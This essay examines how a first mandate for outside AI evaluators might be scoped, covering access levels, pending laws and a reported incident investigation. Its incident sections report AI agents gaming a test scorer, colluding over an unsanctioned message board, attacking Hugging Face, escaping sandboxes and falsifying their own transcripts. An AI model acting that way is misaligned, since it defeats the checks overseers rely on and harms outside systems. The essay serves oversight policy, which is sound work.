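# The first mandate for third-party AI evaluators, and whether it should start narrow

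## Outside evaluators and the call for a first mandate

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that examines an AI developer's models, its safety practices or the incidents its systems cause. The developers discussed here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Evaluators have worked with some of these companies for several years, mostly on terms the companies accepted voluntarily. A mandate would give that work a firmer basis by stating in writing what an evaluator may examine, demand and publish, what actions it may trigger, and on whose authority it acts.

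In late September 2026, no law required developers to submit to third-party evaluation, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

### Who the evaluators are and what they do

Nonprofits do most of the outside evaluation of AI models. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which assesses the capabilities and risks of frontier models. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Redwood Research studies how people might lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research, another small specialist, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Commercial firms have joined them, including the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, and start-ups such as Vals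 AI, which builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks. Governments also run their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes are also separate from the developers, but in the 2026 debate "third parties" usually means private bodies.

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), but funding has begun to grow. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

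Outside evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They may want to know what it is capable of, such as hacking, or whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. Some evaluations cover the company's safety procedures instead. Developers often summarise results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model, though it can contain little detail about how the results were obtained. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of the test. But he also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

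Some of the weakness comes from the terms under which evaluators work. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, then got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

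Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that the developer was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late or too little. Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the monitoring and procedures around the model, which a test of the model alone does not cover. And models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo favours embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer for a sustained period. In the strongest version, they have employee-level access, meaning roughly the same access to internal systems, documents and staff as the developer's own risk assessors.

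### Evaluation, audit, investigation and regulation

An evaluation measures something about a model or a company. An audit goes further by checking conduct or claims against a stated standard, on behalf of someone who will rely on the result. An investigation traces an event back to its causes. Regulation means binding rules and a public authority able to enforce them. A private organisation can evaluate, audit and investigate but cannot regulate, although a regulator can require companies to let the organisation in and can act on its findings.

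Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), to which METR then belonged, tested early versions of the model, and the same team did similar work on Anthropic's Claude. Some observers concluded that METR was now auditing the industry. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* denied that METR had audited either model and described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. All of it took place under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release. The testers also could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task), and they never had the final version, which was better at solving problems than the ones they tested. OpenAI's system card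 for GPT-4 acknowledged that ARC would need both kinds of access before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

The things METR said it lacked make a fair first sketch of a mandate: enough access to reach a sound judgement, a right to publish it, and a decision that depends on it. METR did not ask for this role. It wrote that its priority was the science of evaluation, and that it would be content for governments or other organisations to use its methods. But it named government-mandated access as one of the things that would determine whether it did more.

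### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), stresses that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and went after the "grader" that scored their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic then disclosed that its own Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had got into the real systems of outside organisations. METR helped examine both cases, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other admissions followed, including one about an Australian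 government website, and when California sued OpenAI that November, its attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but it also suggests that the place to look for this kind of failure is inside the developer, where outsiders had seen least.

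### Leicht's proposal

Around 10 September 2026, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, published a plan for what the US government should do next. He worried more about the gap in speed between AI developers and the government than about any one hack. Developers were using AI to build better AI, surprises came every few weeks, and Congress was in recess with midterm elections ahead. He argued that an uninformed government would lose the ability to intervene selectively and would have to choose between letting development continue and shutting it down.

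Leicht asked for two capacities. The first is reactive. When something goes wrong, the government should be able to send someone into the company to report on what happened and what has to change. He thought existing practice was a poor substitute, since evaluators who examined an incident at a developer's invitation got six days and then had to explain publicly how much they had not been allowed to do. The second is permanent oversight of the developer itself. A few outsiders would work in the company's offices with access to its internal messaging system, read logs and request conversations with executives. Leicht wanted them to watch the company as well as its models because, he argued, many of the gravest risks come from institutional decisions, such as how to set up a training run, that people make long before there is a product to test.

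When policymakers asked him what embedded evaluators would do, he gave a remit of "a red button, incident investigation, and safety assessment". He called it narrow and a good start, and said explicitly that it was a stopgap. Fuller governance would have to come later, through industry standards, the states, Congress or executive orders.

The red button is the least developed of the three. Leicht does not say who would press it or what it would stop. Elsewhere in the proposal, the evaluators have little practical authority beyond what the government asks of them, and if a developer seems close to causing a catastrophe, they "have the number of someone in the government who can intervene". On that reading, the button would mainly alert officials, who would keep the power to halt.

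Leicht proposed starting informally. The White House would tell developers that it wanted evaluators admitted, and an official would call a chief executive after an incident. Agreements between evaluators and government departments could follow, then perhaps an industry self-regulatory body, then a statute. Leicht said he would prefer legislation from the start and called the existing situation objectionable, but he did not expect a law in time.

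### Why third parties and not government staff

Leicht gives four reasons for handing this work to private organisations. One is that the government lacks the people. The National Security Agency can run some model evaluations, and CAISI has talented staff but an awkward position inside the Commerce Department. Evaluators, by contrast, are at the front of their field and can hire quickly. His argument holds for the evaluators' skill but much less for their scale. He concedes that they do not quite form an "ecosystem" yet, with METR the closest to being able to do the whole job.

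A second argument for outside evaluators is that they can work for whichever part of government ends up controlling AI policy. The White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department were all competing for that control, and expertise built up inside one of them could be wasted if another won.

Evaluators also already know the developers. They understand the culture and can tell a joke from a warning, whereas a safety team would stop talking if government agents joined its channel. But familiarity can become dependence. NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to keep relations with AI companies cordial, because it gets access to unreleased models and free use of their products. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it also disclosed that some of the staff on one project had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Leicht accepts that capture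 is a real danger. He expects it to ease once a government mandate frees evaluators from depending on an invitation, but he thinks social ties will still leave blind spots, so somebody in government will have to oversee the evaluators. That brings back part of the staffing problem that third parties were meant to solve, though he is probably right that checking evaluators takes fewer specialists than checking frontier training runs.

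Leicht's last reason is about liberty. Embedding people in a company is intrusive, and he does not want political officials doing it; he cites the Chinese Communist Party's presence inside firms as an example to avoid. Using private evaluators keeps the people with deep access outside the government's direct chain of command, but how much protection this gives depends on the mandate. If evaluators act only when officials telephone to ask, the protection depends heavily on the restraint of whoever is in office, and Leicht grants that readers who distrust the administration will be uneasy.

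### Pledges and first agreements

About two days later, the developers acted on their own. In his 12 September essay, Amodei called for slower capability gains and proposed three steps. The first was for every frontier developer to give a team of embedded third-party evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment (whether the models act as their developers intend) during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He immediately committed Anthropic to this step and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. The Guardian's *We must slow the pace* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same".

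The pledges overlap with Leicht's plan, but the evaluators would answer to different people. Leicht wants evaluators to inform the government so that it can act, while Amodei wants them chiefly to make a company's promises verifiable. Under Amodei's pledges, the company invites the evaluators until a law requires otherwise. When Anthropic named Accenture as a partner on 18 September, it admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

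On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. That autumn OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. METR staff began work inside Anthropic in October, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed these agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge.

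In July two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check developers against safety criteria. In September California enacted a framework for such bodies and a state registry of AI auditors. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation with embedded evaluators as one of five elements, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. A formal mandate therefore had support from at least one of the companies it would bind. It was still undecided which powers the mandate should confer first and how limited they should be.

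## What makes a mandate narrow or broad

People who call for a narrow first mandate can mean quite different things. Leicht used the word for a short list of jobs. A developer might prefer evaluators who look at one model for a few weeks and then leave, while someone worried about unaccountable inspectors might care most that they cannot shut a company down. A mandate can satisfy any one of these people and alarm the others. Seven respects cover most of what a drafter has to settle:

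- Tasks are the jobs the evaluator may do. A narrow mandate might cover only tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A broad one adds audits of safety procedures, incident investigations and advice on what to change.
- The object is whatever the evaluator examines. At its narrowest this is one finished model. It is wider if evaluators may examine a training run while it is under way, and widest if they may examine the whole company, including how its managers decide what to train and release.
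- The trigger is the event that starts the work. Under a narrow mandate nothing happens until an incident of a defined kind occurs. Under a broad one the evaluator has a standing right to look.
- Period means both the time allowed for one piece of work and the life of the mandate itself. It can be as short as a few days for a single test or as long as several years of continuous presence.
- Access covers the systems, documents and people the evaluator can reach. A narrow setting is an account through which it can send prompts to a model. A broad one is employee-level access.
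- Publication concerns who learns of the findings. An evaluator with a narrow right reports to the developer alone. One with a broad right publishes its own report, and the developer can redact only on listed grounds that somebody else reviews.
- Power to act is what follows from a finding. In a narrow mandate the evaluator gives advice that the developer may ignore. In the broadest, its finding stops a release or a training run. Between the two lie duties to respond, such as a developer's duty to answer in writing or an evaluator's duty to alert officials.

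The list takes as given who may serve as an evaluator and which developers the mandate binds. Some of the laws discussed below deal mainly with those questions.

### Levels of access

The value of a mandate's other settings depends largely on access. A right to publish does little good if the evaluator saw nothing worth publishing, and a broad list of tasks is of little use if the evaluator can only type questions into a model for three days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common vocabulary for how much access an evaluator gets. It drew on published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on openly available models, and divided access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

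Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its outputs. Fuller black-box access also lets them read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), try checkpoints from different stages of training, and switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. They may also get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and lets evaluators fine-tune it on their own data. With white-box access, they can read and alter the model's internal state while it runs.

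Depth of access matters because black-box testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and may miss a dangerous ability if none of those prompts brings it out. Fine-tuning helps to reveal such abilities, which gives a more reliable estimate of the worst the model could do. Some flaws, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input), are very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data.

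A developer can share information about the training data, how it will deploy the model, its own internal tests, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. For internal tests, minimal disclosure is a bare assurance, such as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Substantial disclosure adds methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts.

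Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. They have to rely on existing tests and cannot rerun the ones that fail. A longer window delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version it ships may differ from the one the evaluators studied.

From these parts the paper builds three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

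| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, chain of thought, a helpful-only version and filters that evaluators can switch off | Outline of training topics, standing instructions to the model, assurances about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
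| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and control over how the model picks its words | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internal state and to its filters | Adds the detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

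Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach of developers today, but practice has often fallen short of AL1, the lowest level. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had four days with Astra. These evaluations were all too short to meet AL1. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

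More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. Access to next-word probabilities lets evaluators reach a statistically sound result from fewer samples, which saves some time. But extensive documentation is of little use to a team that has no time to read it, and deeper access to a model generally takes longer to use. A drafter who accepts less time in exchange for deeper access may therefore leave evaluators unable to make good use of it.

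Developers have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer can address these risks by keeping the model on its own servers, giving evaluators a controlled interface and accounts that expire, and showing them sensitive documents in a reading room. Other industries use similar precautions, which makes the proposal plausible, but nobody has yet tested it with the deepest level of access to the models that developers most want to protect.

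Charnock and colleagues designed the taxonomy for tests of dangerous capabilities, so it leaves out kinds of access that matter for embedded evaluators, such as interviews with staff, internal messages and the records of a decision to start a training run. An evaluator could move freely around a company's offices and still fall below AL1 if it wasn't allowed to query an unreleased model. A mandate to evaluate the company itself needs a second scale, running from published policies, through internal documents on request and interviews with staff, to standing access to internal systems and messages.

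### What the existing texts provide

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it adds no regulatory requirements. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control. Each company will run internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

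The outside evaluator's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so an evaluator could confirm that a monitoring system works as designed without asking whether the design would catch a dangerous model. The clause doesn't set a level of access, a minimum period or a right to publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will work out standards among themselves. When a text leaves such terms open, the developer and the evaluator settle them by contract, and the developer usually has more bargaining power.

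The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is far more detailed. It creates two roles for outsiders, one much broader than the other. The narrower role is an annual compliance audit of "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and an outside auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with it. The developer pays the auditor but cannot tie payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. As with the accord, the company mostly writes the standard itself, though a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

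The broader role belongs to an independent verification organisation (IVO) with a federal licence. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would have to retain an IVO to assess it continuously. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally. The bill treats safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is broadly the risk that it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Evaluators know how to estimate what a model can do, but weighing the chance of a catastrophe against gains in medicine or productivity requires a different kind of judgement, which officials or courts might reasonably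 want to make themselves.

Both the auditor and the verifier would have access to the materials, records, personnel and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. The developer may forbid an auditor to take notes or copies and may require it to read documents on the premises. The developer's restrictions on a verifier must be narrow, and the verifier must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. This disclosure requirement adds little work and prevents a developer from restricting an evaluation and then presenting the result as a full one. "Reasonably necessary" is a looser protection, because an evaluator and a developer may disagree about whether a given task requires fine-tuning the model or reading the minutes of a meeting. A developer that unlawfully refuses a verifier access would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

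Verifiers would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report before the government saw it. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident such as a loss of control over a model. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days. Officials could challenge a redaction as too broad and read the full report on request. The bill is less clear about the annual audit. One provision gives officials the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

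The verifier's power to act is much more modest than its access. It recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The section on verifiers does not directly require the developer to carry out a recommendation, though the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when correction becomes mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides whether to order a halt. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

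The bill would not put evaluators inside companies quickly even if Congress passed it. The first annual audits would be due a year after enactment. Licensed verifiers would come later, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and it will lapse if both chambers have not passed it by the end of this Congress in early January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the shape of any federal effort on AI was still unclear (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

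Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Time is the firmest of these terms, at 20 business days or more for most model evaluations. For monitoring after release, evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, and its chain of thought. The rest depends on the word "appropriate", which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but warn that the Code allows other readings.

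The table sets these texts against the seven respects. The column on the Code follows Charnock and colleagues' account of it.

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Bill | Bill | Voluntary code linked to the AI Act |
| Tasks | Check that controls work as intended | Check compliance with the developer's framework | Judge whether safeguards are adequate and recommend corrections | Test models and their safeguards |
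| Object | The company's controls, in training and deployment | The company's framework and internal controls | The company's framework, governance and safeguards, including internal use of models | Individual models |
| Trigger | Not set | Once a year | Standing, with extra assessments after incidents | Risk assessment before release, monitoring afterwards |
| Period | Not set | Not set for each audit | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
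| Access | Not set | Records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary", under security limits | The same, with narrower limits that the report must disclose | "Appropriate" |
| Publication | Reports go to a board committee | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report, with official review of redactions | No provision described |
| Power to act | None for the evaluator | Recommendations | Recommendations, an opinion on the reply, referral to the government | No provision described |

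These texts do not fall on a single line from narrow to broad. The accord covers a company's controls in both training and deployment, so its object is fairly broad, but it guarantees the evaluator almost nothing. The Code covers only single models, but it is the only one of the texts that sets a minimum time for an evaluation.

The state laws are more relevant to the two questions that the seven respects leave out. California's two laws of September 2026, SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on the registry of auditors, help settle who may do the work. A developer can use a registry to see which auditors the state recognises, but the registry alone does not oblige the developer to give any of them access.

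A federal statute could override part of this state activity. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the federal bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names Illinois SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state frontier-safety statutes that this clause targets. It dates from July, before California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405. Those two laws also deal with third-party auditing and verification, but a court might have to decide whether a framework for verifiers or a register of auditors counts as an obligation on developers. If Congress adopted the clause, the breadth of the federal mandate would matter even more, because states would have less room to add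 what it left out.

### Leicht's remit and its opposite

Leicht's remit is narrow mainly in the power it gives evaluators to act, because it leaves decisions to the government. It is about as broad as a mandate can be in what evaluators examine and what they can access, since it places them inside the company continuously. The bill gives its licensed verifier a similar remit, with more detailed rules on publication, and Leicht would base a statute on much of the bill's language.

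A mandate can also be narrow in the opposite way. An evaluator might get black-box access to one finished model for 20 business days and run a fixed set of tests of whether it helps with biological weapons. The evaluator never enters the developer's offices or reads internal messages, but the developer may not release the model if it fails. A company worried about its trade secrets might call this the narrower of the two mandates, while one with a launch date to meet would probably prefer Leicht's.

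The two would also catch different problems. Suppose a developer's agents begin to attack outside systems during training, as OpenAI's did during a test in July. Leicht's evaluators could see the attack in the logs and call an official, who would have to understand the warning and be willing to act on it. The evaluator with the veto would not know about the attack, because no one would have sent it a model yet. Now suppose a finished model gives real help with a pathogen. The evaluator with the veto would block the release even if no official in Washington wanted to intervene. Leicht's evaluators could report the danger, but the release would go ahead unless the developer or the government stopped it.

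Mistakes also have different consequences. If one of Leicht's evaluators raises a false alarm, an official can ask questions before anything stops. A false alarm from the evaluator with the veto halts a product at once, and a missed danger gives the model an approval that people may trust too much. Both kinds of mistake are also most likely when testing is black-box and brief. Charnock and colleagues suggest their deepest level of access when a release decision depends on the result. A drafter who wants to give evaluators more power should therefore expect to give them more access too, which makes the mandate with shallow access and a veto the harder of the two to defend. Broad access with little power can leave well-informed people watching a danger that nobody with authority acts on, but a government can correct that later by giving weight to findings that are already sound.

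## Incident investigation

Outsiders have tried incident investigation more publicly than the other two jobs in Leicht's remit. In the summer of 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, and wrote what was then the fullest account of the episode. They had access because OpenAI invited them, and they investigated only matters it had agreed to.

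### METR's framework and the Hugging Face inquiry

On 28 July 2026 METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a framework for such investigations. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead the investigations into the worst ones, or at least review those investigations in depth.

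METR's questions cover both conduct and causes. Investigators should find out which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards on. They should trace how the agent's reasoning changed, and ask whether it deceived people, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. To understand the causes, they should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address them. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could get basic facts out sooner.

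A day later OpenAI agreed to an investigation of the narrower kind. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out its terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They were to answer seven questions: which models took part and how OpenAI was using them, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. The first six have close counterparts in METR's framework, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

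The visit to OpenAI's premises was planned to last two days, ending on 31 July. After the investigators raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote out, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 in API credits, to analyse the material. The report came out on 26 August.

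The table pairs the main questions with the access they call for. Interviews with staff would help with all of them.

| Question | Access it calls for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and how did their reasoning change? | Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
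| Would they have done worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the models in similar situations | Out of scope, and the main model was unavailable |
| Did training produce the behaviour? | Automated searches of the training data, ideally with experiments that leave parts of it out | Out of scope |
| Would the planned remedies work? | The same access, plus the remedies themselves | Out of scope |

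The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules, so they worked together to fool the automatic scorer. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Platformer reported that an automated search of the material found only three to six examples of agents briefly considering whether to alert a human.

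Wijk and colleagues also concluded that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. This corrected the usual account from late July, which was that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. A developer that believed the earlier account might respond only by guarding its answer keys better. The corrected account is more worrying because it describes agents working against the process that was supposed to check them.

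### What counts as an incident

An investigator needs a rule for when to start. METR (2026) rated agents' misbehaviour on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) or using resources without permission. Deceptiveness covers steps to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Neither scale measures damage, so an agent that escapes its sandbox and then does nothing still rates high for overreach.

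A rule based on overreach suits a mandate better than one based on harm. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and on 4 July their traffic caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems. A rule based on overreach would have covered both events, while a rule that required harm to an outsider would not have allowed an inquiry until the agents broke into Hugging Face a week later.

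A low threshold would trigger many investigations. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents across the major developers, as The Decoder noted, and investigating each on the scale of the Hugging Face inquiry would overwhelm a field of a few dozen organisations. METR sensibly suggests logging every incident and investigating only the most serious in depth. But if the developer alone chooses which cases are serious, it can pass over the embarrassing ones.

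Limiting the definition to misaligned behaviour would also be a mistake, because a harmful action does not by itself show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's intentions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on "model forensics", reports that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. If a mandate covered only "misalignment incidents", someone would have to answer the inquiry's main question before the inquiry could begin.

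### Who opens the inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily brought in METR after their incidents. In an interview for *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said he thought the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Voluntary reporting also limits Leicht's plan, in which an official phones a chief executive after an incident, because the official has to hear about the incident first. A power to order inquiries therefore needs to come with a duty to report incidents.

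Victims can also raise the alarm. Hugging Face analysed its own systems and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The company had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

Some outsiders investigate without anyone's consent. *Incident Investigations*, published by Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, collects cases based on the traces that agents leave on the public internet. In one case from October 2026, volunteers described what looked like an agent searching historical newspapers but could not identify the model or who was running it. In another, they named several models that had tried to get round a website's restrictions but could not establish that any had succeeded. Work like this can show that something happened, but finding out why usually takes records that only the developer has.

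A mandate could therefore let victims and outside researchers request an inquiry, and have someone other than the developer, such as Congress, decide whether to open one. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack in September, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. Senators can question a company's executives and put public pressure on the company, but they would still need technical specialists to reconstruct what 700 agents did.

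### Preserving the records

OpenAI lost some of the evidence before anyone knew it mattered. After the outage on 4 July, its security staff investigated how agents had gained administrator rights over an internal software store. On 6 July the company switched to a fresh copy of that system, which by its own account erased every message the agents had left there. The repair was reasonable, but it fell within the period the investigators later had to examine, and nearly everything they reviewed dates from 7 July or later.

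Most of the surviving transcripts also lacked small parts of an agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the computing power and time available, so the investigators devised their own method of approximating them. To test how complete their material was, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main period. Any evaluator who has to rely on data selected by the developer could use the same check, and a mandate could require it.

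Agents can also tamper with the evidence, which is a harder problem. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the scorer and did not consider human investigators, but a falsified record misleads investigators too. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

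A duty to preserve evidence should therefore start as soon as a developer suspects an incident, before anyone has negotiated the terms of an inquiry. It should cover transcripts, system logs, the test environment's settings and the model itself, which was one of the biggest gaps at OpenAI.

### Access to models and staff

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model that OpenAI said it had never intended for production. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This looks like a failure to preserve the model at least as much as a decision to keep outsiders away. Nobody could rerun the model to see what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

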